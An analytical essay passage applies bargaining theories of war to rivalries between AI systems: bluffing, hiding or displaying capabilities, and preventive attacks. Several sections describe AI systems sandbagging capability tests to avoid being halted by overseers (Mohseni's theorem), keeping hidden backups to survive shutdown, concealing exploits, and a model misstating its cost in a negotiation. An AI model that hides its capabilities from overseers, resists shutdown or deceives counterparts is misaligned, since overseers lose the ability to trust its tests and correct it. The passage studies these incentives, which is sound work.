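The advantage of striking first, which matters so much in Ou's model, narrows the range of bargains that both sides prefer to war. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 of what is at stake, and A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.65 if B does. A then wants at least 0.65 of the stakes to give up its surprise attack, and B will concede at most 0.75. If the two chances are 0.85 and 0.55, A wants at least 0.75 and B will concede at most 0.65, so no bargain will hold. This happens whenever the advantage of going first exceeds the total cost of the war. Fearon doubts that the advantage has often been that large between states. The powers that went to war in 1914 had been at peace until then with the same weapons. But even a smaller advantage narrows the range, which leaves less room for error when one side misjudges the other.

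### When one side knows more

Now suppose that A knows its own chance of winning and B doesn't. B thinks that chance is either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability, so the average is still 0.7. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or goes to war. A strong A will accept no less than 0.8, and a weak A no less than 0.4.

| B's offer to A | If A is weak (0.5) | If A is strong (0.9) | B's average | Chance of war |
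|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A accepts, B keeps 0.2 | A accepts, B keeps 0.2 | 0.2 | None |
| 0.4 | A accepts, B keeps 0.6 | A fights, B expects 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.3 | One half |

B rationally risks war because the low offer is better for it on average. It knows that offering 0.8 would keep the peace, but this would give a weak A more than it needs to accept. If B could see A's strength, it would offer 0.8 to a strong A and 0.4 to a weak one, and it would keep 0.4 on average without any war.

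B would make the safe offer if it thought A was more than twice as likely to be strong as weak. At even odds, B gambles on a low offer whenever the gap between A's two possible chances of winning is larger than the total cost of the war, as it is in the example, where the gap is 0.4 and the cost is 0.2. If B could narrow the possibilities to 0.75 and 0.65, the safe offer of 0.65 would leave it 0.35, while a low offer of 0.55 would leave it only 0.3 on average. So B needs to know A's strength only to within a margin set by the cost of war. A more destructive war widens that margin, which is one way shared power grids and networks favour peace.

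Someone who knew only as much as B could not predict whether this dispute would end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's theory generally cannot predict which disputes will end in war, because the theory's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Explaining why a particular war broke out is therefore like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Why A's word doesn't settle the matter

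B can't learn A's strength by asking. A weak A that passes for a strong one gets 0.8 instead of 0.4, so it will claim to be strong, just as a strong A would. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, announcements with no direct effect on payoffs don't change the risk of war, as long as the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random.

In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and Russia would have issued the same warning if it had been bluffing.

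Like a gesture of goodwill, a show of strength is convincing only if a weak A would lose more by making it than the 0.4 it would gain from being believed. A strong A has little reason to make one here, because it gets 0.8 whether B offers that much or forces a war. It would do so only if it also received a share of the losses that peace avoids. Between states, mobilizing troops can be convincing because it creates a real danger of war, which a weak side fears more, but this also means that trying to avoid a war by proving one's strength may start one. A later section discusses when such displays are worthwhile.

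A strong A may also prefer to look weak. Suppose its 0.9 chance of winning depends on a flaw in B's software that B hasn't noticed. If A proves its strength by pointing to the flaw, B repairs it, A's chance falls to 0.5, and B can offer as little as 0.4. If A keeps quiet and fights, it gets 0.8. It might also act weak so that B doesn't look for the flaw. Much of an AI system's strength against a rival would probably consist of ways into the rival's machines, which the rival could close if it learned of them.

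Japan was in a similar position before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at one half if it attacked immediately, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 1. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises during 1903, but Russia refused them, mainly because its leaders thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected the Russian leaders' mistake, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

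### Measuring the strength of an AI system

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human power in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are unusually hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and there have been no wars of this kind to learn from. Trained models are also hard to interpret and often behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training.

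All of this would be equally true between two AI systems. Some of Goldstein's other reasons would matter less, such as the difference in how fast humans and machines make decisions, or people's tendency to assume that AI systems will always be docile. Goldstein also worries that humans and AI systems would draw different conclusions from the same data, but two AI systems might differ less. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, suggests that systems built from the same underlying model may find it easier to reason about one another.

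Uncertainty about strength doesn't cause war if both sides share it, an objection Goldstein considers. If neither A nor B knows whether A's chance of winning is 0.9 or 0.5, both will estimate it at 0.7 and again accept any split from 0.6 to 0.8. The owner of a new AI system may know this little about what it can do. The risk of war returns when one side runs tests in private. An operator that tests its model against a copy of a rival's defences learns something the rival doesn't know, and then has the same reasons as A to exaggerate or hide the result. Goldstein adds that bluffing may work better than usual when everyone is so unsure.

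Rapid progress also makes old information misleading. After the UK AI Security Institute's network tests, a rival that still judged OpenAI's systems by the model released in July would have been badly wrong by December. Fast growth can also undo a bargain that both sides accept today. A later section covers this commitment problem.

Goldstein's remedies for the information problem include better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, research on interpreting models, and war games that involve AI systems. These would not have to be very precise because, by the rule above, reducing uncertainty below the cost of a war would be enough.

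### Whether very intelligent agents would ever fight

Some writers on advanced AI think that sufficiently intelligent agents would never go to war. They argue that the two sides in a war must disagree about its likely outcome, so at least one of them is wrong. Rational agents would compare their evidence, agree on the odds and divide the resources accordingly. They might simulate the war, or fight it over one percent of the resources, and treat the result as binding. They might also merge into a single agent that pursued both sets of goals, weighted by each side's strength.

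Fearon cites an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. In the example above, neither side reasons badly. B knows exactly how uncertain it is, but it lacks evidence that A controls. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* concludes that general progress in AI may not remove such failures, because they come from strategic incentives and not from a lack of ability. Greater ability could help B infer more from what it sees, but it could also help A bluff better.

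The proposed procedures have the same problem. An accurate simulation needs the details that make A strong, and even mentioning a secret advantage gives B a reason to look for it. A could safely reveal the advantage if B had already bound itself to give A the larger share and to make no other use of what it learned. But A would need a way to check that B was bound. A later section on agents that read each other's code covers this.

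A better argument for optimism applies when A can prove its strength without weakening itself. If every strong A gains by showing its proof, B can conclude that an A which shows nothing is weak. Economists call this unravelling. The argument fails if the proof uses up the advantage, as it would have for Japan. A strong A may then stay silent too, so B learns little from silence.

DiGiovanni takes a position between the two in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds the usual arguments for expecting this unconvincing and overconfident.

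Private information is only one of several possible causes of conflict. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) classify the causes of conflict between AGIs that are rational in the game-theoretic sense. They call a conflict costly if all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome. Agents that could credibly disclose what they know and bind themselves to agreements could avoid the costly conflicts that come from private information or commitment problems.

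Two causes would remain. One is miscoordination, as when two agents each commit irrevocably to demanding 70 percent before learning what the other has done. The other is a preference for conflict, for example out of spite, in which case there may be no peaceful outcome that everyone likes better than conflict.

Clifton and colleagues also suggest that capable AGIs might lack the means of disclosure and commitment, either because the computations involved may be fundamentally hard or because adopting tools that make cooperation easier may be too risky for any AGI while several are still racing to develop.

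### What language models do with private information

In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested how ten language models bargain when they know more or less about each other. They mostly set copies of the same model against one another, and they told every agent to maximize its own gain.

In the simplest game, a seller knows what an item costs it and a buyer knows what the item is worth to it. Both know that these figures were drawn from the range 20 to 100. They take turns proposing prices for two, four or six messages, and the last message can only be an acceptance or a rejection. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Each model played 30 negotiations at each message limit under each of three conditions, and in every negotiation some price would have benefited both sides.

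- With the least information, each agent knew only its own figure.
- With coarse information, it also knew that a mutually profitable price existed.
- With full information, it knew both figures.

In the coarse condition, the agents know roughly what Fearon's rational states always know, that some bargain is better for both. They didn't always find one, and they agreed more often when they had full information, as Fearon's theory would predict. With six messages, copies of Grok 4.7 reached agreement 80 percent of the time with coarse information and every time with full information. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70 to 93 percent with full information.

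But the agreements also became very lopsided. On a scale where an equal split of the gain scores 1, the average score of Grok 4.7's agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, and that of GPT-5.1's fell from 0.84 to 0.24. Grok 4.7's sellers took 98.7 percent of the gain when they moved first and 17.4 percent when they moved second. Other models used the information more evenly. With six messages and failed negotiations counted as zero, full information raised the average score of seven of the ten models, including GPT-6 Sol's, which rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

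One of the negotiations in which the agents had the least information failed much as Fearon would predict. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26, and each time the seller replied that the offer was below its cost. Yet the seller had privately noted that the second offer would give it a profit of 2.6. In its own notes, the buyer relied on the false claim and estimated the seller's cost at somewhat above 25. The seller turned down 26, which would have earned it 3.6, and neither side got anything. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't show the seller intended to deceive.

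Unverified talk was more useful in a second game, where two agents swapped goods they valued differently. When the conversation grew from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's combined gains rose by 30.6 percentage points when the agents had the least information and by 2.8 points when they had full information. A good swap benefits both sides, so the agents have some reason to tell the truth about what they want, whereas a weak A in Fearon's model has no such reason to be truthful.

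When agents in this game had exact information, rather than knowing only which goods the other agent preferred, the combined gains of Claude Sonnet 5's agents rose from 72 to 86 percent of the maximum, while those of GPT-6 Sol's agents fell from 98 to 91 percent. With exact information, GPT-6 Sol's agents more often answered an offer with one that was better for themselves but worse for the pair.

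In all these games, agents that fail to reach a deal lose only the deal. The researchers also supplied the information truthfully, which a rival might not do. The results are therefore evidence about how models bargain, and only indirect evidence about whether they would fight.

The third game was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one final price at the same time. Nine of the ten models achieved lower total gains with full information than when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked. Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 95 to 64 percent of the maximum, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97 to 62 percent. Sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many profitable trades fell through. This resembles the miscoordination that Clifton and colleagues describe, since the agents could see how much there was to gain but made incompatible demands. Rivals that knew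 each other's strength exactly might fail in the same way if they had to commit to their demands without negotiating first.

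## Hiding a capability or displaying it to deter

A strong side may keep quiet about its strength because proving it would help its rival prepare. In a long rivalry that silence has a drawback, because a weapon can't deter an attack if nobody knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. An American general launches one before the Soviets have told anybody about the machine.

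Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film *Dr. Strangelove* to introduce a harder problem. The Soviets gained nothing by keeping their doomsday machine secret, because it would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it. Many real weapons, however, stop working once the other side understands them. If American cyberattacks can disable North Korean missiles before launch, they do so through flaws that North Korea could repair if it knew about them.

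Secrecy also hinders the owner. Many players in classified American war games know only that a secret weapon exists and is supposed to work, and one player called this "magic pixie dust". Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon may fail in a war if its owners never practise with it.

### When states reveal a secret weapon

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that the case for revealing a capability is stronger when its owner could replace it if the rival learned to counter it. The case is also stronger when the rival may be unable to counter it or slow to try. Most earlier writers thought states had little reason to reveal secret weapons. That view is more plausible in a crisis, when the weapon may be needed soon, than in decades of peacetime competition, when a display can also win over allies.

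According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The United States kept it secret because it was irreplaceable and the Soviets could have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published its intercepts of Soviet air-defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the United States had other ways to listen, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for a Soviet service that disliked change.

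The long case study in *Conceal or Reveal?* concerns American efforts to find Soviet missile submarines, which could retaliate after a nuclear attack only if they stayed hidden. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to come fairly close to American shores. During the 1960s the US Navy became very good at tracking them. It kept this ability secret because it feared that the Soviets would build quieter submarines.

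Spies gave the secret away, and Polmar and Moore, in an excerpt from their book *Cold War Submarines*, date the Soviet source inside the US Navy to the late 1960s. The Soviets responded, as the Americans had feared, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability. But the response was slow. An American submarine could still trail a Soviet missile submarine in 1978, and Cote dates truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. Meanwhile, longer-range missiles had let the Soviets keep their submarines in defended waters near home.

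In 1985 and 1986 American officials announced a strategy of hunting these submarines. By then Soviet spies had already reported most of what the announcement revealed, so silence protected much less than it had in the 1960s. This case fits the general rule, but one country's record with one weapon is limited support for it.

Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, lists three other reasons states reveal weapons in a crisis: to avoid having to use force, to make brinkmanship less risky, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A display may therefore come from the losing side. Displaying a weapon also risks spreading the technology, which Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated in *Correspondence* with reference to Green and Long's argument.

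### The break-even point

Suppose an AI system has a secret weapon that would save it from destruction in 80 percent of attacks. If it keeps the weapon secret, there is a 30 percent chance that its rival attacks, so its chance of destruction is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. If it displays the weapon, the rival builds a partial defence, and the weapon then works in only 40 percent of attacks. If the chance of attack after the display is *a*, the chance of destruction is 0.6*a*, which equals 6 percent when *a* is 10 percent. Displaying the weapon therefore makes the system safer only if it cuts the chance of attack by more than two-thirds, to below 10 percent.

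In general, displaying is better when

aD/aH < fD⁻¹ × fH,

where aH and aD are the chances of attack with the weapon hidden and displayed, and fH and fD are the weapon's failure rates in each case. Here the right side is 0.2/0.6, or one third. The more a weapon depends on secrecy, the harder it is to justify showing it. If it failed only 5 percent of the time while secret and still 60 percent once shown, the display would have to cut the chance of attack from 30 percent to 2.5.

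This calculation counts only destruction as a loss. If an attack that the system survives does a quarter as much harm as destruction, preventing attacks is worth more and the break-even point rises from 10 to about 17 percent. A risk that the secret will leak makes the choice between hiding and displaying matter less, but it doesn't move the break-even point as long as a leak would deter the rival and help it prepare exactly as much as a display would.

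A display deters a rival less once the rival has built a good defence, and a weapon that the rival can fully counter deters it only until that defence is ready. Building the defence took well over a decade for a Soviet submarine fleet, but it may take days for a software flaw.

### Pretending to be weak

In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, and China wanted them to stop. It secretly sent more than 300,000 soldiers across the border, who hid from aircraft by day. In late November the American command, which thought that at most about 70,000 were there, launched an offensive meant to end the war by Christmas. A massive Chinese counterattack defeated it. The strategist Thomas Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, because entering openly and early might have persuaded the UN command to halt.

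Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, explains China's concealment of its troops in Korea in 1950 as a response to two conflicting incentives. China would have got better terms by looking strong, but if the Americans were coming anyway, it would fight better by looking weak, because troops that revealed themselves early risked destruction from the air.

In the model, A demands a share of a prize worth 1. B accepts or goes to war, and it can prepare before fighting. Suppose that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 and that preparing reduces B's by another 0.1. A strong A wins with probability 0.9 against an unprepared B and 0.6 against a prepared one. A weak A wins with probability 0.1, or about 0.07 if B prepares. Preparing is then worthwhile only if B thinks A is more than 25 percent likely to be strong.

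There is an equilibrium in which a weak A always demands 0.4 and a strong A sometimes does the same:

- **A strong A demands 0.8.** B concludes that A is strong, refuses 80 percent of the time, and prepares whenever it refuses. A gets 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.56 on average.
- **A strong A demands 0.4.** B can't tell whether A is strong, refuses 40 percent of the time, and doesn't prepare. A gets 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.56.

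If B initially thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong A imitates a weak one a third of the time. If it did so more often, B would be suspicious enough to prepare.

The main condition is that B finds it worthwhile to prepare against a strong opponent but not against a weak one. If preparing took almost no resources, B would prepare against everybody, and A would gain nothing by looking weak. AI systems that patch their software routinely, whoever they think their rivals are, therefore have an advantage. Slantchev also finds that feints become rarer as surprise becomes more damaging, because less suspicion is then enough to make B prepare.

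A rival's silence is poor evidence of weakness here too. In Korea, the Americans based their estimate partly on the absence of preparations they expected from a serious opponent.

### Leaving a rival in doubt

A side can also refuse to show anything, whether or not it has weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may have tried to acquire advanced weapons. Inspectors could determine cheaply and without error whether the small power has them, but only if it lets them in.

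Some leaders of the big power would always attack, some never would, and opportunists would attack if they thought the small power was probably unarmed. Suppose an opportunist gains 2 by attacking an unarmed small power and loses 6 by attacking an armed one. The opportunist will hold back if the chance that the small power is armed is above 25 percent. If inspections reveal whether the small power is armed, being unarmed invites attack, which gives it a strong reason to arm. If nobody can tell, a small power that arms slightly more than one time in four is as safe from this opportunist as one that always arms.

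In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the small power always tries to arm if its weapons will be visible, but tries less often if they will stay hidden and are expensive enough. At a high enough cost, every kind of leader in the big power prefers not to know whether the small power is armed, because the small power then tries to arm less often.

Ambiguity can protect an unarmed country only if armed countries refuse inspection too, since otherwise a refusal would reveal weakness. Armed countries refuse because the big power also worries about a "crazy" leader who might share weapons with terrorists. Such a leader always tries to arm, so a country that chose to reveal its weapons would look as if it had one and might be attacked. If the big power did not fear weapons in the wrong hands enough to attack, armed countries would reveal theirs and ambiguity would protect nobody. An AI system might have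 a similar reason not to display its attack tools, if a rival would take them as a sign of hostility.

Creating doubt about whether it is armed doesn't always help a country. Doubt protects an unarmed country, but bolder opportunists may attack an armed one that would have deterred them by declaring its weapons. Doubt also doesn't stop a leader who would attack regardless. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought that would embolden his enemies. The United States still invaded in 2003.

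### Showing that one can retaliate without showing how

To deter an attack, a system has to convince its rival that it could hit back, but it doesn't have to explain how. Holmes makes this point by defining a capability as the ability to do something, such as sink ships from hundreds of miles away, rather than as the missile that does it. A navy can demonstrate that ability and keep the missile's technical details secret.

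Claiming a capability isn't enough to deter a rival, because a weak system would make the same claim. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets see that its stealth aircraft worked, while reportedly feeding them false information about the technology. The CIA concluded in 1988 that Soviet knowledge of stealth might help focus research on countermeasures, but the agency had no evidence of a working countermeasure. Green and Long present such deception as a way to avoid choosing between hiding a capability and displaying it, at least for a while.

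What an AI system could safely show depends on what its strength consists of.

An exploit, a working method of breaking into particular software, is the worst thing to display, because the target can then patch the flaw and anyone else who sees the exploit can copy it. But a system that can easily find new exploits might sacrifice one to show that it can find more. In Green and Long's terms, that exploit isn't unique. The UK AI Security Institute's network tests suggest that some systems may be able to replace their exploits fairly easily.

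General skill is easier to show without losing it. A system could solve new problems set by a neutral tester, which would show a rival that its network was at risk without revealing which flaw an attack would use. The rival could then strengthen all its defences, but that is much harder than fixing one flaw.

Revealing computing power doesn't use it up either, and the largest data centres are visible from space anyway. But they do give an attacker a target, which a later section discusses.

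Surviving copies may be the most useful thing to show, because they reduce the benefit of striking first. A system could shut down an entire site in front of its rival and resume from a backup somewhere else. This would prove the backup exists without revealing its location, as long as the rival couldn't trace the connection. But a backup only shows that the system would survive, and the rival must also believe that the restored copy would have the machines and the skill to retaliate.

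Observers may judge a display by features that are poor measures of capability. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships, in which Soviet ships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while the better American ships looked unimpressive because they carried theirs inside the hull. A high score on a well-known test could likewise mislead a rival.

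### Why peaceful and hostile systems might both hide their strength

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, proves that under certain conditions both hostile and peaceful AI systems hide their strength, so concealment does not distinguish them. The theorem concerns humans who test an AI and then decide whether to halt it. The AI may or may not be highly capable, and may or may not be aligned with human interests, and its capability is independent of its alignment. A capable AI can hide its capability at some loss to itself, and the test catches some of those that do.

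Suppose that 30 percent of capable AIs are misaligned. Running an aligned one is worth 10 to humans, and running a misaligned one is worth −40. On average a capable AI is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so humans halt any AI they know to be capable. A less capable AI is worth 4, and they keep it running.

A capable AI that shows its strength is therefore certain to be halted. If the test catches a fifth of those that hide, hiding gives it an 80 percent chance of staying in operation. It will hide as long as the burden of hiding is less than 80 percent of the value it places on continuing. The same is true of an aligned AI, which has slightly more reason to hide if it also values the good it would do by continuing. Among the capable AIs that pass as weak, 30 percent are still misaligned, so their apparent weakness is no evidence of their aims.

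Humans must also be willing to trust a test result that shows weakness, which requires that capable AIs not be too common. In this example, capable AIs can make up at most half of all AIs. If they make up a quarter, humans gain an average of 2 per AI, compared with 3 if the tests showed each AI's true capability.

The result depends on an aligned AI being willing to deceive people to keep operating. If it valued honesty enough, it would accept being halted. Only misaligned AIs would then hide, and catching an AI hiding would be strong evidence that it was misaligned. People in the model also treat an AI they catch hiding no worse than an honest one. Mohseni recommends against deciding whether to halt an AI on capability alone, since that gives every capable AI a reason to hide.

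Van der Weij and colleagues showed, in 2025 work that Mohseni cites, that language models can be made to deliberately underperform on tests of their capabilities. Their result doesn't establish that models would do so to protect themselves.

Much of the theorem also applies to a rival that would preventively attack any system it knew to be strong. Peaceful and hostile systems would again both have reason to look weak. But humans in the model can always halt an AI, whereas an attack may fail. If attacks succeed with probability q, the most a system should give up to hide is proportional to q. When q is 0.7, that is 56 percent of the value of continuing, compared with 80 percent when success is certain. If a system is so well backed up that its rival would not attack if it knew, the system should show its strength. The incentive to hide is greatest for a system strong enough to provoke an attack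 but not strong enough to survive one.

The theorem also assumes that weakness is safe. Many AI systems would face two audiences, such as human overseers who would shut down a strong system and a rival that would attack a weak one. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one adversary inclined to attack weakness and another inclined to pre-empt growing strength. Staying ambiguous can be an equilibrium, depending on how aggressive the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. An AI system might show its strength to the rival in private, but the rival could then report it to the overseers.

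## Attacking a weaker rival before it grows stronger

Two rivals that know each other's strength exactly may still go to war if that strength is about to change. The growing side will be able to demand more later, and it can't make a binding promise now that it won't. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell shows how this can make a preventive attack the better choice for the stronger side, even when both sides would prefer a peaceful bargain.

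### Why the rising side's promise isn't enough

Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 1 in every period, and both value each period at 0.9 times the one before. The prize is worth 10 in total. War permanently decides who gets the prize but destroys a fifth of it, leaving 8. A would win today with probability 0.8, so war now is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to A and 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to B.

Next period, A's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 and stay there. B could then get 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 by fighting, so it will accept no less, which leaves at most 4.4 for A. Today, B can credibly offer A at most the whole prize for this period and 4.4 from the next period on. That offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 to A, which is less than A expects from fighting now, so A attacks.

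Both sides can see that they would do better if A took 70 percent of the prize forever, which would give A 7 and B 3. B would promise this today, but one period later keeping the promise would still be worth only 3 to B, while war would be worth 5.6.

If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, B could get 2.4 by fighting next period. Peace could then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 7.84 to A, so A would have no reason to attack. With these numbers, A has a reason to attack only if its chance of winning would fall below 0.5.

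Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the amount the rising side can get by force grows by more than war would destroy. In the first case, the amount B can get by force rises from 1.6 to 5.6, or 5.04 after discounting. This increase of 3.44 is larger than the 2 that war destroys, so bargaining fails. In the second case, the increase is only 0.56.

Peace is easier to keep when power shifts slowly, because B has more time to give A the whole prize while A is still strong. If A's chance of winning a war falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in equal steps over five periods, peace can be worth up to 6.69 to A, slightly more than war. If the same fall takes four periods, peace is worth at most 6.33, and A attacks at once.

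Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks. A side that keeps negotiating instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

Better information doesn't prevent wars of this kind and may make them start sooner. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure how much he wanted. It went to war as it became more confident that he wanted more than it would ever concede.

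The same problem arises when a share of the prize can't satisfy a side's goal. An AI system that needs nearly all of a pool of chips might prefer the gamble of war to any split (see the earlier section on bargaining). Powell replies that the two sides could instead hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, without destroying anything. Both would prefer the lottery to war, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

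### Concessions that make a rival stronger

Chips are both a prize and a means of winning the next conflict. A side that gives some away to keep the peace will therefore be weaker when its rival asks for more.

A shift in power doesn't always lead to war. Powell discusses a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the states never fight, and the weaker one gives up territory a little at a time. War becomes a risk when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would change the balance abruptly. Powell finds that when war destroys a fifth of the prize and both sides are patient, war is certain only if the chance of winning would jump by at least 25 percentage points.

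Goldstein gives two examples from a conflict between people and AI systems: whether an AI may improve itself, and whether people may keep a switch that turns it off. Any compromise on either would itself shift power. Two AI systems would face a similar problem if one asked the other to let it train a successor. A few more chips might make little difference, but permission to train a much better model could give the system that received it a large advantage in any later conflict.

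A strong side might also attack a rival that isn't growing, if guarding against it indefinitely would use too many resources. In 1953, Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Suppose that in the example above, A holds 70 percent of the prize, a share worth 7. If A must spend 0.15 on defence in every period, peace is worth only 5.5 and war, worth 6.4, is better. An AI system that had to use much of its computing power to watch a rival could make the same calculation.

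### Which rivals the strong attack in simulations

The states in Powell's model know what the other side wants. Kuusela and Roy examined a strong civilization that expects a weaker one to overtake it but may not know the weaker one's intentions. Each civilization knows where the other is, so the weaker one can hide only how advanced it is.

When attacking carried no penalty, the strong civilization always attacked. Another version gave the attacker a penalty one-tenth as large as the penalty for being destroyed, mainly to represent moral reluctance. A strong civilization that knew its rival shared this reluctance never attacked, because a rational rival that overtook it would gain nothing by attacking.

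This changed when the strong civilization thought its rival was equally likely to be reluctant or to have no scruples. It then attacked in 14 to 23 percent of trials if it was nearly certain of being overtaken, but never if it thought being overtaken was less likely than not. The experiment suggests that uncertainty about intentions can cause preventive attacks, but its margins of error are just under 25 percentage points, so it gives little indication of how often.

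In the second simulation in *Dark Forest Theory*, civilizations appear at different times, start small and grow. They learn how dangerous the universe is by watching what happens to others, and they use Ou's formulas to decide whether to hide and whether to strike. A strike is more likely to succeed when the attacker is much more capable than its target.

| Size of the civilization found | Share that non-hostile civilizations struck |
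|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
| Larger | None |

The strike formula explains most of this pattern. If a strike on a much weaker rival succeeds 98 percent of the time, the threshold for striking falls to about 2 percent, plus a small amount for the attacker's own losses from striking. Removing all the hostile civilizations barely changed the median share of discoveries that ended in a strike, which was 37 percent without them and 36 percent with them.

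These strikes are partly preventive and partly opportunistic. Without sudden fivefold jumps in capability, the median share fell to 18 percent. The jumps may encourage strikes because a small neighbour could soon become dangerous, or because they make civilizations more unequal. When Ou removed growth and made all civilizations equally capable, none struck first, and 87 percent of newcomers lived for at least 100 steps, compared with 13 percent with growth. The strikes also nearly stopped when attackers had more to lose.

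### Growing in secret

A weak system that expects to become strong has a reason to hide its progress until an attack would no longer work. Most newcomers in Ou's simulation died because they started out broadcasting, before learning that this was dangerous. In Kuusela and Roy's experiment, the weaker civilization hid its capability in 31 to 50 percent of trials when intentions were uncertain, compared with at most 8 percent when each side knew the other was reluctant to attack. Hiding helped by making the stronger side less sure that it was about to be overtaken.

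In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it, and there is peace. But if it can go undetected, a state may be tempted to arm in secret before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack on weak evidence.

Such attacks can often hit a rival that hasn't armed, as a small example shows. B can spend 2 on a secret weapon that is worth 3 to it if A doesn't attack and nothing if A does, because an attack destroys the weapon. A loses 10 if it leaves an armed B alone, and 2 if it attacks, whether or not B is armed. If B never armed, A would never attack, so B would gain by arming. But if B always armed, A would always attack, and B would lose what it spent. In equilibrium, B arms one time in five and A attacks one time in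 three. Since A can't see whether B has armed, four in five of its attacks hit an unarmed B.

Four out of five of A's attacks are therefore mistakes, because B hasn't armed. That proportion rises when A loses less by attacking. If A loses only 1, B arms one time in ten, and nine out of ten attacks are mistakes.

Monitoring would not have to be perfect to prevent this. Suppose A attacks only when it detects the weapon, and detects it in time in more than a third of cases. B then loses more on average by arming than it gains, so B stays unarmed and A has no reason to attack on suspicion. For AI systems, this would mean detecting a secret training run or a large theft of chips before the new system was ready.

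A weak system could also let its rival inspect it. Inspection should help against a rival that only wants to prevent a shift in power, but it could be fatal against one that attacks weak systems because they are easy targets, as in Ou's simulation. The weak system may not know which kind of rival it faces.

The stronger side also has choices short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state shares its interests. The declining state responds with limited containment, which gives a hostile rising state less reason to fake cooperation. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, and the declining state doesn't go to war. An AI system or its operator might similarly restrict a rival's access to chips or networks. But the model still predicts preventive war when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are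 incompatible with its own, and rival AI systems might have incompatible goals.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

Nuclear weapons are the best historical test of whether states attack before a rival's power grows, because a bomb can quickly change the balance of power and usually takes years to build. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without the bomb. Most of these attacks took place during wars that had other causes. Examples include the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr.

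In peacetime, states considered attacks far more often than they carried them out. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. This count evidently leaves out American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, between the two Gulf wars. Fuhrmann describes about ten plans that states seriously considered and then dropped:

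- Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona facility during the 1967 crisis.
- The Soviet Union asked the United States in the 1970s to help it attack a South African plant.
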